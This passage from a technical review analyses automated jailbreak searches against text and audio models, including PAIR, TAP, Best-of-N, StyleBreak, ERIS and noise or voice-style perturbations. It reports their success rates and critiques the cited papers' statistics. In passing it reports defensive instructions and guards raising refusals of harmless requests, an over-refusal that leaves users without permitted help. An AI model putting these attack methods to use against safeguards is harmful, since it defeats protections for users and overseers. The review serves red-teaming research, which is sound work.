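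PAIR beat TAP, the tree search, on eight of the ten models in this part of the test, reversing the earlier order of the two methods. *LJ-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for two small open-weight models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. PAIR got highly harmful answers from both, while TAP barely improved on the baseline for Gemma-2B. Better attacker models may be one reason. The 2023 comparison used Vicuna-13B, which is weak by current standards, and a stronger model may produce fewer off-topic prompts for the filter to remove. The outcome may also depend on how many queries each method had.

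*ADVERSA* (2026) tested still newer targets on a small scale. An attacker model held five conversations each with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and four of the fifteen ended in a jailbreak. Three of the four came in the first round, before the attacker model had seen any answer. Feedback could have helped only with the fourth, which came in round two against GPT-5.2. Four successes are too few to settle much, but they fit the pattern that Chao and colleagues found. The attacker model also refused to write an attack three times when the target was Gemini, which made Gemini look somewhat more resistant than it was.

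### Feedback stored in weights

GPTFuzzer retains feedback in a pool of templates, PAIR in a transcript, and reinforcement learning in the attacker model's weights. Each candidate the attacker model writes receives a reward based on the target's answer, and training adjusts the weights so that candidates like the successful ones become more probable. The search is guided in the sense defined above, because the weights that produce the next candidate depend on all the earlier rewards.

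In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) train their attacker model with GRPO, an algorithm that compares candidates within a group. Suppose the attacker model writes eight candidates for the toy model. Seven score 1 and one scores 5, so the average is 1.5. The update makes the candidate above the average more probable and the seven below it slightly less probable. Their attacker model also receives the scores of its earlier suggestions as input, so the same feedback affects it through both its input and its weights.

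This attack succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, a defence that adds optimised text to the prompt. Nasr and colleagues used it alongside other attacks to test twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Unlike a pool of templates, weights let the attacker model apply what it has learned to requests it has never seen. But a tester can read a pool and delete a bad template, which isn't possible with weights. What the model has learned can also go out of date. In *GPT-Red*, the defending model trains at the same time, so an attack that receives a high reward early on may receive none later.

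### Reusing old feedback

A tester may collect the jailbreaks that one search found and send them to another model. *AutoRISE* (2026) does this with 104 prompts that TAP had developed against GPT-5.2. Feedback shaped each prompt, but the new test is blind because the prompts stay the same whatever the new target answers. A test with an attacker model that was trained on feedback is also blind if the model's weights no longer change and it doesn't see the new target's answers.

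Feedback from one target can still be useful against another if the two are similar. Mehrotra and colleagues took 42 prompts that TAP had used to jailbreak GPT-4 Turbo and tried them on other models. Of these, 34 worked on GPT-4o, 6 on Claude 3 Opus, and none on Llama-2-7B.

### When every refusal is the same

Suppose the toy model answers every failed attempt with "I can't discuss that colour." The verdict, score and wording are then the same for every failure, so even a search that is guided against other targets becomes blind. TAP chooses arbitrarily which candidates to keep. In GRPO, all eight candidates earn the average reward, so the weights don't change. PAIR's attacker model keeps revising its prompt, but the target's answers don't help it choose what to change.

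Making all refusals alike removes the feedback that guides the search, but it doesn't reduce the number of inputs that would work, so the search can still succeed by luck. If each candidate has one chance in a thousand of working, PAIR's 90 queries give it a chance of 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or about 9%.

Many products come close to this situation, because a separate filter replaces unsafe answers with a standard refusal. Mehrotra and colleagues tested this by placing the filter Llama Guard behind their targets. TAP's average number of queries against GPT-4o rose from 16 to 50, but its success rate stayed about the same, at 96%. Against GPT-4, the number of queries hardly changed and the success rate fell from 90% to 84%. Failures still gave the search varied feedback, because the target's own refusals and its harmless but unhelpful answers came through in their original wording.

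A search that has stalled completely needs another source of information. If the target reveals token probabilities, these may differ even when the refusals match. Otherwise the search can run first on another model whose answers do vary, as Mastermind does when it gathers its strategies from an open-weight model. This helps only if what works on that model also works on the target.

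## Mutating speech: wording, voice and waveform

A search that attacks a voice system can change the sound of a request as well as its wording. Feng and colleagues sort these changes into four layers by where each change acts on the path from the spoken request to the answer. The table illustrates the layers with the example of a person asking a voice version of the toy model what colour a clear sky is.

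| Layer | What changes | Toy example | What the language model in a cascaded system receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The words spoken | A quiz question about the sky | The new words |
| Manner of speaking | Accent, emotion, age, gender, pace | The same question in an angry voice | The same words, unless the recogniser mishears them |
| Waveform | The recording | The same question with rain behind it | The same words, unless the recogniser mishears them |
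| Internal representation | The numbers an audio model computes from the sound | A shift in those numbers towards an answer | Nothing, since only text passes between the two parts |

Only changes to wording reliably reach the language model in a cascaded system. Changing an audio model's internal representation usually requires access to the model's internals, so black-box searches change the wording, voice or waveform.

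The layers overlap a little. Feng and colleagues count a change of language as a change in the manner of speaking, because the intent stays the same. But a cascaded system receives different text when a question is asked in Welsh, so for that system the change is also one of wording.

They also compared wording, voice and waveform directly by attacking ten open-source audio models with 100 harmful requests. The plain spoken requests succeeded 7% of the time. Reading a text jailbreak aloud raised this to 18%, hiding the request among harmless material raised it to 17%, and placing it in a story raised it to 38%. Best-of-N reached 46% when it varied the manner of speaking and 22% when it varied the waveform with changes such as noise, echo and pitch. Best-of-N had several attempts at each request, while the wording attacks seem to have had only one, so these results don't prove that voice matters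 more than wording.

A guard model that screens incoming audio cut the success rate of jailbreaks read aloud from 18% to 0.4%, but it only cut that of Best-of-N over manners of speaking from 46% to 44%. A guard that recognises jailbreak wording can apparently miss a plain request in an unusual voice. Giving the audio models a defensive instruction cut the success rate of Best-of-N to 10%, but it also raised their refusal rate on harmless requests from 17% to 46%.

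### Keeping the meaning

A mutation is only useful if the new recording still asks for the same thing. If x is the original request, m a mutation and s the success score, the search should look for the m that maximises

s(m(x)), subject to sim(m(x), x) ≥ τ

where sim measures how similar two requests are in meaning and τ is the lowest similarity the tester accepts. The hard part is measuring sim.

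One quick method is to run a speech recogniser on both recordings and count the words that differ, but this count can be misleading. If noise turns "What colour is a clear sky?" into "What colour is a clear ski?", only one word in six has changed, but the question no longer makes sense, while "What's the colour of a clear sky?" differs from the original by three edits and asks the same thing. A tester can instead have a language model compare the meanings, or ask people to listen, which is slower but also shows whether a person could understand the recording.

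Several attack papers rely on weaker checks. Huang and colleagues describe their text mutations as meaning-preserving and their noise as mild enough to leave speech intelligible, but report no measurement of either. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *StyleBreak*, have GPT-4 rewrite each request in an emotional tone, with an instruction to keep the core meaning. Zhang and Lin (2025), in *ERIS*, add background sounds and claim that people hear natural speech with harmless noise behind it. They report no listening test. (A person who can follow the speech would also hear the harmful request, so the noise hides very little from a human.)

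The judge provides some protection, because it can compare the answer with the original request. If noise turns the toy question into one about skis, a good judge will not count the answer as a jailbreak, but a crude one will. One measure in *StyleBreak* counts every answer that lacks a standard refusal phrase as a success. By that measure, an older attack that spells out the harmful words letter by letter succeeded 57.5% of the time on average, but a stricter classifier counted only 4.5% of its answers as successes. The models often just repeated the spelled-out request.

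With a cascaded system, the constraint conflicts with the aim of the search, because a perturbation must change the transcript to have any effect but must not change the meaning. For example, the recogniser might transcribe "Is the sky blue?" as "Is the sky blew?" A filter that looks for the word "blue" would miss this, while the language model could still interpret the question correctly. A search that requires a perfect transcript rules out such errors.

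### Searches that change the sound

The simplest search over sound treats a recording as something with a few adjustable settings, such as speed, pitch and the loudness of added noise. Song and colleagues (2025), who built the benchmark AJailBench, use *Bayesian optimisation* to choose the settings, with a constraint that the meaning should survive. The method suits problems where every trial is expensive. It has four steps:

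1. Try a few settings and score the target's answers.
2. Fit a statistical model to the results. For each untried setting, this model predicts a score μ and gives an uncertainty σ, which is larger far from the settings already tried.
3. Choose the next setting by a rule that favours both high predictions and high uncertainty. A common one picks the largest μ + κσ, where κ is the weight on uncertainty.
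4. Try that setting, add the result and return to step 2.

Suppose κ is 2. A setting close to a good earlier one has a predicted score of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, for a total of 6. A setting in an unexplored region has a predicted score of 3.5 but an uncertainty of 2, for a total of 7.5, so the search tries that one. This resembles the UCB rule in GPTFuzzer, except that UCB learns about each template separately. Bayesian optimisation assumes that similar settings have similar effects, so one trial also gives evidence about nearby settings.

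Song and colleagues report that even small distortions that kept the meaning made leading audio models noticeably less safe. But the recordings already contain jailbreak wording before any search for distortions begins, because AJailBench, according to Feng and colleagues, starts with text jailbreaks that a speech synthesiser reads aloud.

StyleBreak varies how a request is spoken, using 70 styles that combine seven emotions, five age groups and two genders. For each style, GPT-4 rewrites the request in the right emotional tone and a speech synthesiser reads it in a matching voice, so the search changes wording as well as sound. Li and colleagues found that different requests succeeded in different styles, so no single style is best, but trying all 70 on every request would be slow. They therefore trained a small neural network, called a policy network, to select a style for each request.

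The network has three outputs, for emotion, gender and age. Given a request r, the probability of a style is

p(emotion | r) × p(gender | r) × p(age | r)

Training on 200 requests makes the choices that earned high rewards more probable. Because of the product form, the network has to learn only 14 probabilities per request instead of 70, but it can't represent some patterns across combinations. If the toy model complied with requests in the voice of an angry old man or a cheerful young woman, but not an angry young woman or a cheerful old man, the network could not learn that pattern. Once trained, the network chooses a style from the request alone, so its use on a new request is blind by the definition in the previous section, although feedback shaped its weights.

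Li and colleagues tested the network on 50 new requests with three attempts each, adding one part of the method at a time. The figures are success rates:

| Version | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 10.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| With emotional wording | 15.3% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| And a random voice style | 17.2% | 9.6% | 35.1% | 14.8% |
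| And a learned choice of style | 30.5% | 22.2% | 37.8% | 16.9% |

Each addition contributes between seven and eight points on average across the four models, but the gains differ widely between models. Learning to choose the style added about 13 points on each of the two Qwen models and less than three on the others, or about one of the 50 requests. The emotional wording would also work on a cascaded system. When Li and colleagues typed the rewritten requests into the same four models without audio, the average success rate rose from about 1% to about 9%.

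Li and colleagues also changed only the speaker's age and gender, keeping the words fixed. The models were most resistant to children's voices and least resistant to elderly ones, with an average gap of 13.3%. Male voices were more effective than female ones at eliciting harmful answers, by 8.3%. The researchers conclude that the models are safer with higher-pitched voices. But the models may instead have understood the synthetic children's voices less well, which could reduce harmful answers without making the models any safer. Only checking whether the models understood the requests could separate these explanations.

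The four models are small and open. Li and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the same styles that the network trained on Qwen2-Audio had chosen. On GPT-4o, which was harder to jailbreak, the styles added a modest 2.1% to 9.5% to the success rate of existing attacks.

ERIS leaves the voice alone and evolves the background. It uses a *genetic algorithm*, which combines and alters its best candidates much as Mastermind does:

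1. Mix the spoken request with sounds from a library of 33 types, such as rain, drums or birdsong, to make the first set of recordings.
2. Play each recording to the target and have GPT-4o score the answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. A score of 5 ends the search.
3. Keep the better half.
4. Blend random pairs of the survivors into new recordings.
5. Occasionally add a new sound from the library to one of them, and return to step 2.

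Suppose one recording has the toy question with rain behind it and another has the same question with a ticking clock. Blending them keeps the question at about the same volume, because it is in both, but makes the rain and the clock quieter. Step 5 instead makes room for the new sound by turning everything else down slightly, including the speech. Repeating it often enough could make the question inaudible. The score should prevent this, since a model can't give a harmful answer to a question that is inaudible to it.

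Zhang and Lin report that ERIS succeeded on 91% to 100% of 100 requests against four open-weight audio models, averaging 95%. Best-of-N, which randomly changes properties such as pitch and speed, averaged 51%. Zhang and Lin credit the evolutionary search for the difference, but the two methods also make different kinds of change, and the paper gives no query budget for either. It also doesn't report how many requests had already succeeded with the random mixtures in step 1, and if that number was high, evolution contributed little.

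Successful recordings often contained drums when the target was MiniCPM or Qwen-Audio, and clock ticks or birdsong when it was Qwen2-Audio. Zhang and Lin interpret these sounds as each model's particular weaknesses. But a sound can be frequent among successes because the search tried it often, so the counts should be compared with those from failed recordings.

### Searching over wording and sound together

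In *'From Prompt to Perturbation'*, Huang and colleagues search both layers at once and test the method on cascaded systems and end-to-end audio models. Their Flanking Attack places each forbidden request in a fictional setting and surrounds it with harmless questions. For the toy model, a speaker playing a character in a story might ask for the colour of grass, then of a clear sky, then of snow. Feng and colleagues, who credit the flanking idea to a 2025 paper by Chiu and colleagues, found that hiding a request among harmless material was the weakest of the three wording attacks they tested, so the fictional setting may matter more.

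Three mutations change the text by shortening, expanding or rephrasing it. Three perturbations change the sound by adding background noise, altering the speed or adding an echo. A candidate's score is the share of its 25 answers that break the rules, which gives the search a graded signal.

The search keeps three pools. The first holds prompts in clean speech, the second holds the original prompt with one perturbation, and the third holds mixed candidates, which have two perturbations and possibly new wording. It begins with four samples: the original prompt in clean speech, with noise, with altered speed and with echo. After that, it follows these rules:

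- If the clean sample wins the first round, the next candidate is a new version of the prompt, again in clean speech.
- If a perturbed sample wins the first round, the next candidate combines the two best perturbations.
- If a later clean candidate has the best score so far, the search changes its wording again. Otherwise it takes the best earlier candidate and adds the two best perturbations.
- If a mixed candidate has the best score so far, the search changes its text and keeps its sound. Otherwise it changes both.

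Here is how a run against the toy model might go, with invented numbers:

| Round | Candidate | Answers with "blue", of 25 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean, noise, speed, echo | 2, 6, 4, 1 | Combine noise and speed |
| 2 | Noise and speed | 9 | Best so far: new wording, same sound |
| 3 | New wording, noise and speed | 7 | Not the best: change both |
| 4 | Third wording, noise and echo | 12 | Best so far: new wording, same sound |

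The search has no rule for returning from a mixed candidate to clean speech, so once a clean candidate loses, every later candidate has two perturbations, even if they contribute nothing. The search also chooses perturbations on little evidence. If a sample's true success rate is 20%, 25 attempts will give five successes on average, with a standard deviation of two, so the difference between 6 and 4 successes in the first round of the example could easily be chance.

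The paper's description of the method is inconsistent in places. When a clean candidate falls short, the search continues from the best clean prompt according to the prose, but from the best clean or mixed candidate according to the printed algorithm. Elsewhere, the paper describes the search as picking two perturbations at random. Huang and colleagues also attribute the search's speed to favouring mutations that have worked well before, but the printed rules include no way to track this, whereas TurboFuzzLLM keeps running scores. Their evidence is that, in successful candidates, noise accounted for about half of the perturbations and rephrasing for 39% to 50% of the text mutations. As with the drums and birdsong in *ERIS*, these shares would be more informative alongside the same shares for failed candidates.

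Huang and colleagues ran the search on 21 forbidden requests and six systems: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Qwen2-Audio, SALMONN, a combination of the recogniser Whisper with the language model Qwen2, and DuplexCascade. Most of these date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates mostly describe older systems. The longest test ran for 15 rounds. With one candidate per round and 25 queries per candidate, that takes 21 × 6 × 15 × 25 = 47,250 queries, and three extra samples in the first round bring the total to 56,700. The paper's summary lists 8,820 audio inputs, or 70 for each pair of request and system, which matches neither the 450 queries nor the 18 recordings that 15 rounds would produce per pair.

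### What wording and sound each contribute

The paper's ablation gives average rates over the 21 requests. The rates in the last two columns come from the best round of each search, which makes them look better than they should compared with the first two.

| System | Jailbreak prompt, no perturbation | Plain request with noise | Mutated prompt with noise | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.224 | 0.338 | 0.743 | 0.816 |
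| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.136 | 0.414 | 0.762 | 0.807 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.281 | 0.386 | 0.810 | 0.883 |
| SALMONN | 0.352 | 0.362 | 0.705 | 0.765 |
| Whisper + Qwen2 | 0.307 | 0.371 | 0.776 | 0.834 |
| DuplexCascade | 0.539 | 0.348 | 0.733 | 0.790 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that text mutation and perturbation reinforce each other, since neither works well alone and the two together work very well. This would follow if they had tested mutated text alone. They apparently did not. The first column seems to hold prompts that the search never mutated, as the paper calls them "direct" prompts and mentions adaptive mutation only for the versions with perturbations. Arranging the GPT-4o figures by wording and sound shows the gaps:

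| Wording | Clean speech | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | No figure | 0.338 |
| Jailbreak prompt, not mutated | 0.224 | No figure |
| Jailbreak prompt, mutated | No figure | 0.743 |

No row is complete, so the effect of noise on the same wording can't be determined from the table. Scores in the noise column rise from 0.338 to 0.743, but this rise combines the effects of the jailbreak prompt, its mutations and the choice of the best round. Mutated text in clean speech might score 0.3, which would make noise essential, or 0.7, which would make it almost irrelevant.

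Huang and colleagues could probably fill some of the gaps from their own records. The first round of every search tests the unmutated prompt both in clean speech and with noise, which is the comparison missing from the middle row. To fill the bottom row, they would have to rerun the search with the perturbations switched off.

The lack of a figure for plain requests in clean speech also makes the results harder to interpret. On five of the six systems, a plain request with noise did better than a specially designed jailbreak prompt without it, and on Gemini it did three times as well. Noise may be very powerful, but these systems may also have often answered the plain requests without it, or the long prompts may have worked badly as speech.

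Speed and echo followed the same pattern as noise, with slightly lower success rates. On GPT-4o, mutated prompts reached a success rate of 0.695 with altered speed and 0.657 with echo. The full method, which can combine perturbations, had a success rate 0.045 to 0.073 higher than mutated prompts with noise, so most of the success doesn't depend on combining perturbations. In a separate test by Huang and colleagues, random mutation did worse than the search.

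Three of the four GPT-4o rates don't fit the number of attempts. With 21 requests and 25 repeats, each rate should be a whole number of successes divided by 525, but no whole number gives 0.224, 0.338 or 0.816 after rounding. Some attempts may have failed for technical reasons and been left out of the average, but the paper doesn't mention this.

### What noise can do to a cascaded system

Although Whisper and Qwen2 form a cascaded system, the attack success rate on it rose from 0.307 for the unmutated prompt to 0.776 for mutated prompts with noise. This increase of 0.469 is close to the increases of 0.519 on GPT-4o and 0.529 on Qwen2-Audio.

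The noise may have helped the attack by causing transcription errors, such as "blew" for "blue", or it may have done very little, with most of the rise coming from the text mutations and the choice of the best round. The second explanation seems more likely, because Huang and colleagues describe the noise as mild enough for the speech to stay intelligible. If it is correct for this system, text mutation may also account for much of the similar rise on end-to-end models, which they attribute in large part to sound.

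A tester who runs Whisper and Qwen2 locally can find out whether noise helped by saving the transcripts. If the transcripts are the same with and without noise, the noise can't have helped. If they differ, the tester can type both into Qwen2 and compare the answers. Huang and colleagues don't report the transcripts or how many errors they contained.

They also claim that cascaded systems take longer to jailbreak, often five to seven rounds, while end-to-end models such as Qwen2-Audio typically take two to four. The paper's table of first successes only weakly supports this. Over the 21 requests, the first success took an average of 3.2 rounds for Qwen2-Audio and 4.2 for Whisper with Qwen2, a cascaded system that was jailbroken within four rounds on 13 of the requests. DuplexCascade, also cascaded, took 5.2 rounds on average, but so did SALMONN, an end-to-end model. GPT-4o and Gemini took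 3.9 and 4.8, but they can't be used in this comparison because outsiders don't know for certain how GPT-4o handles audio, and the paper doesn't establish Gemini's design. With two systems of each kind, the differences within each kind are as large as the difference between them.

In the same table, Whisper with Qwen2 took exactly one round more than Qwen2-Audio on every one of the 21 requests, and DuplexCascade took exactly two more. The searches involve random choices and targets whose answers vary, so separate runs against three different systems should almost never line up like this. The paper doesn't explain the pattern, and until someone does, the round counts are poor evidence about any difference between the two designs.

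### Playing the attack through the air

An attacker who uploads an audio file controls exactly what the target receives. Playing the recording aloud near a microphone is less reliable, because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all add distortions the attacker can't control. Huang and colleagues tested this by playing their recordings from a phone across a quiet room to a laptop.

The paper gives two sets of average success rates for the experiment, one in the caption of its chart and one in the text:

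| System | Uploaded file | Through the air, caption | Through the air, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.816 | 0.827 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.807 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Whisper + Qwen2 | 0.834 | 0.782 | 0.785 |

The differences between the two sets are small, and both support the main finding that most of the attacks still work when played across a quiet room. Gemini and the cascaded system lose about five points in both sets. For GPT-4o, the direction of the change depends on which set is right, so the experiment can't show whether the room made any difference. A noisy room or a more distant microphone could reduce the attack's success much more.

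The discrepancy matters more for the comparison with VoiceJailbreak, an earlier attack that uses handwritten spoken stories and reported 0.778 on GPT-4o through the air. The new method's overall average is 0.787 in the caption and 0.783 when calculated from the rates in the text, but both averages include two systems that VoiceJailbreak's figure doesn't cover. On GPT-4o alone, the new method's lead is larger, at 0.034 or 0.049, but VoiceJailbreak's figure comes from six forbidden scenarios and the new one from 21 requests. Huang and colleagues call the comparison only a reference point because the two tests used different requests, prompts and procedures.

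## Guided search compared with blind sampling

A guided search is worth the added complexity only if it finds more jailbreaks than random variation would with the same number of queries. Random variation is a stronger baseline than it sounds, so it helps to know first how often it succeeds on its own.

### Best-of-N in 2024

The best-known blind method is Best-of-N. Hughes, Price and colleagues tested it in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. For text, their program shuffles letters inside words, capitalises letters at random and replaces a few characters. "What colour is a clear sky?" might become "wHAt cuoolr iS a cLaer sKy?", which a person can still read. For speech, it changes the speed, pitch and volume of a recording and adds background noise, music and speech.

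Each altered version is tried once and is made from the original request, not from an earlier version. GPT-4o judged the answers, and Hughes and colleagues checked by hand every answer it flagged.

They allowed up to 10,000 tries per request for text. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are history:

| Target | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
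| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

Best-of-N also succeeded on 94% of requests against a small Llama 3 model, and 52% against a version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breakers. With speech and up to 7,200 tries, it succeeded on 59% of requests against Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% against Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% against the voice version of GPT-4o and 87% against DiVA, an open audio model. Hughes and colleagues estimated that a 100-try run on GPT-4o cost about $9.

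Both the program's alteration of a request and the target's answer are random. To separate their effects, Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times unaltered. For text, Best-of-N with 500 tries did 3.5 times as well as this repetition on two of the three models they highlight, and 22 times as well on the third. For speech, it did 3 times as well on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as well on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

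The paper seems to mix up two of the text models. Its discussion of this test gives success rates after 500 tries of 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while its cost table gives 66% and 57%. If the discussion swapped the names, the factor of 22 belongs to Claude, and plain repetition would have succeeded on about 19% of requests to GPT-4o, 7% to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5% to Claude. Repetition therefore accounts for some of Best-of-N's success, but the alterations account for most of it.

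The alterations still worked when Hughes and colleagues set the target models to pick the most probable word every time, which removes nearly all the randomness from the answers. The success rate on text fell by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 percentage points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Repeating the unaltered request in this setting barely raised the success rate.

### Lucky draws

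Most Best-of-N successes come from inputs that the target usually refuses. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful inputs again, the inputs worked only about 20% of the time overall, with averages of 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. A few reliable recordings pull up the audio average. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the median recording that had worked once worked again in about 2% of repeats.

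An alteration that works on one request also tends not to work on others. Hughes and colleagues applied 480 random audio alterations to every request, and no single alteration broke more than 4% of the requests on either Gemini model. When they systematically combined promising alterations, the best combination broke 5% on Flash and 8% on Pro. An attacker who finds a recording that works therefore learns little that would help with the next request. This matters for guided search because feedback is useful only if the attacker can use one success to decide where to look next.

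### Why the curve rises slowly

If each try at a request succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then all N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

In Best-of-N, p covers both the draw of an alteration and the draw of an answer. It also differs from request to request. Suppose half the requests have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.001:

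| Tries | Easy half | Hard half | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 82% |

If every request had the average chance of about 5% per try, a hundred tries on each would break 99% of them. The mixed set reaches only 55% because its requests vary in difficulty. By then the easy ones have all been broken, and the remaining tries go to hard ones.

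A real set of requests has many levels of difficulty instead of two. Hughes and colleagues found that the number of tries a request needed was spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many requests fell between 10 and 100 tries as between 100 and 1,000. They also found that a simple formula fits the resulting curves well. With S for the success rate,

−log(S) = aN^(−b)

Here a sets the starting level and b sets how fast the curve rises. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate S was 41.2% at 100 tries and 78.0% at 10,000, so −log(S), using natural logarithms, fell from 0.887 to 0.249. This gives b of about 0.28, so every tenfold increase in tries multiplies −log(S) by about 0.53. The formula then predicts a success rate of 62.5% at 1,000 tries, compared with an observed rate of 62.7%.

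Hughes and colleagues used the formula to forecast how often an attacker would succeed with more tries. They fitted it to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the success rate at 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio). The forecasts tended to be too low for models with high final success rates. One cause is that their estimate of the early part of the curve gave no chance of success to any request that had failed on all 1,000 tries. When they gave those requests a small chance instead, the error on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's text results fell from 3.3 points to 0.9, but the forecast for the same model with images was then 32 points too high.

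The formula also can't show whether every request would eventually succeed, because it makes S approach 100% as N grows, whatever the values of a and b.

### A challenge to the power law

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that Hughes and colleagues' formula is wrong in principle and fits only over a limited range. When S is close to 1, −log(S) is almost equal to the share of requests still unbroken, so the formula implies that this share shrinks as N^(−b), with b fixed. Biroli argues that b instead grows with N.

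The disagreement is about how many requests are extremely hard. If the density of requests with a very small p is proportional to p^(b−1), the unbroken share falls as N^(−b) and the power law holds. Biroli assumes that the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve (a log-normal distribution). There are then fewer extremely hard requests, so the unbroken share falls further and further below the power law as N grows.

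He derives this from a physical picture in which an unsafe answer has to get over a barrier. For one request and one alteration, the chance of an unsafe answer is

p = e^(−α − η/T)

where α is the request's basic resistance, η is an extra barrier that depends on the random alteration, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the target's answers are. (If the expression exceeds 1, p is 1.) Five numbers describe how α and η vary over a whole set of requests. Fixing those five numbers fixes the entire curve, including what happens if the attacker collects several answers to each altered version.

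Biroli fitted the model to results from up to 100 alterations per request, then predicted the share of requests that would remain unbroken after up to 10,000. He tested this on two small Qwen models, with three ways of labelling answers as unsafe. His predictions were off by a factor of at most about 1.2. A rival formula, which assumes a different distribution of p, was off by a factor of up to about 2, and the power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 after a few hundred, and showed no sign of levelling off.

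He also explains an exponential drop that other researchers have reported at large N. In any finite set, the hardest request eventually dominates, so the drop reflects the size of the test set. The same drop appears in the two-group example above, where the unbroken share is half of 0.999^N, a pure exponential, once the easy half has been broken.

Biroli's results call for caution, partly because his main judge was poor. People who checked a sample from one of the models agreed with 14% of the answers it had flagged as unsafe, compared with 79% for a stricter judge, so the curves based on the first judge mostly count answers that weren't harmful. His model also came out ahead with the stricter labels. He tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise to their internal representation of the request, which requires white-box access. He reports that his model's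 structure also holds when the program alters characters.

The two papers also cover different parts of the curve. On the smaller Qwen model, with the lenient judge, fewer than one request in a thousand had still not succeeded after several hundred tries, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still resisted 22% of requests after 10,000. A power law may be adequate in the range where Hughes and colleagues used it and fail beyond that. They noticed that GPT-4o's curve bends towards more success than a power law predicts, as Biroli's account would predict. If he is right, a power law fitted to a short test will underestimate how often an attacker succeeds with many more tries.

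### Twenty random tries on ten audio models

Newer evidence on blind sampling comes from the May 2026 test of ten open-source audio models by Feng and colleagues, which the previous section introduced. Best-of-N had 20 tries at each request, while the narrative attack had one. The table adds the time each attack took and its success rate against the guard model and the defensive instruction:

| Attack | Success rate | Seconds per request | With guard | With instruction |
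|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 0.071 | 3.3 | 0.044 | 0.003 |
| One narrative rewrite | 0.376 | 11.9 | 0.162 | 0.097 |
| 20 waveform variations | 0.223 | 58.5 | 0.189 | 0.022 |
| 20 voice variations | 0.458 | 74.8 | 0.441 | 0.098 |

The voice variations have the highest success rate but take more than six times as long as the narrative rewrite, mostly because a synthesiser has to speak each new version. An attacker could try six rewrites in the same 75 seconds. If the outcome for each request never changed from one rewrite to the next, six would do no better than one, at 38%. If every request had the same chance of success and the rewrites were independent, at least one of the six would succeed 94% of the time. The true rate is somewhere between these two figures, so the rewrite could easily be the better attack for a given amount of time.

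By the same reasoning, the Best-of-N results need to be compared with a test that repeats the plain request 20 times. A plain request succeeded 7.1% of the time on its first try. Repeating it 20 times could give a success rate anywhere from 7%, if the models always answered the same way, to 77%, if every request had an equal chance on every model. Both Best-of-N results fall inside that range, so without the comparison they don't show how much of the success came from changing the voice or waveform and how much came from having 20 tries.

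Part of the reason the guard is weak against voice variations may be that it has to stop all 20, while the attacker needs only one to get through. With the defensive instruction, a single rewrite worked as well as 20 voices. Like the instruction, the guard also made the system worse for ordinary users, with refusals of harmless requests rising from 17% to 31%.

None of these attacks uses feedback. The two forms of Best-of-N both picked mutations at random and had the same number of tries, but one succeeded twice as often as the other. The set of mutations an attack draws from can therefore make a large difference by itself, which is one reason to doubt that feedback alone explains ERIS's lead over Best-of-N.

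### Attempts to guide the search for sounds

Before settling on Best-of-N, Hughes and colleagues tried guiding a search over the same audio alterations. One method built a chain of alterations, at each step testing up to 50 candidates on 60 requests and keeping the one that raised the success rate most. The success rate on those requests rose moderately and levelled off after about 12 steps, but on new requests the chain generally did no better than unaltered audio.

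Hughes and colleagues also tried CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws settings from a probability distribution and shifts it towards settings that scored well. The success rate did not trend upward. They describe these results as preliminary.

Both methods searched for one alteration that would work on many requests. There may have been none to find, since the best combinations worked on at most 8% of requests. Their failures are weaker evidence against a search that attacks a single request and scores each candidate over repeated tries, as the search by Huang and colleagues does.

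Two other tests are more relevant to that case. In the first, Hughes and colleagues made small changes to recordings that had worked on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The original recordings worked again in about 15% of repeats. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" around the request lowered the rate to about 2.5%. Even recreating the recording with the same settings, so that it sounded identical but had a slightly different waveform, lowered the rate to about 10%. Hughes and colleagues suggest that guided searches may therefore struggle to beat Best-of-N, because they improve by trying neighbours of good candidates. But a neighbour is worth trying if it is more likely to work than a fresh random alteration of the same request, and a 2.5% success rate might still be higher than that of a fresh alteration.

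In the second test, they trained simple statistical models to predict from a recording's settings whether it would succeed. Given one success and one failure, the best model would rank the success higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The settings therefore carry a little information that a search could use.

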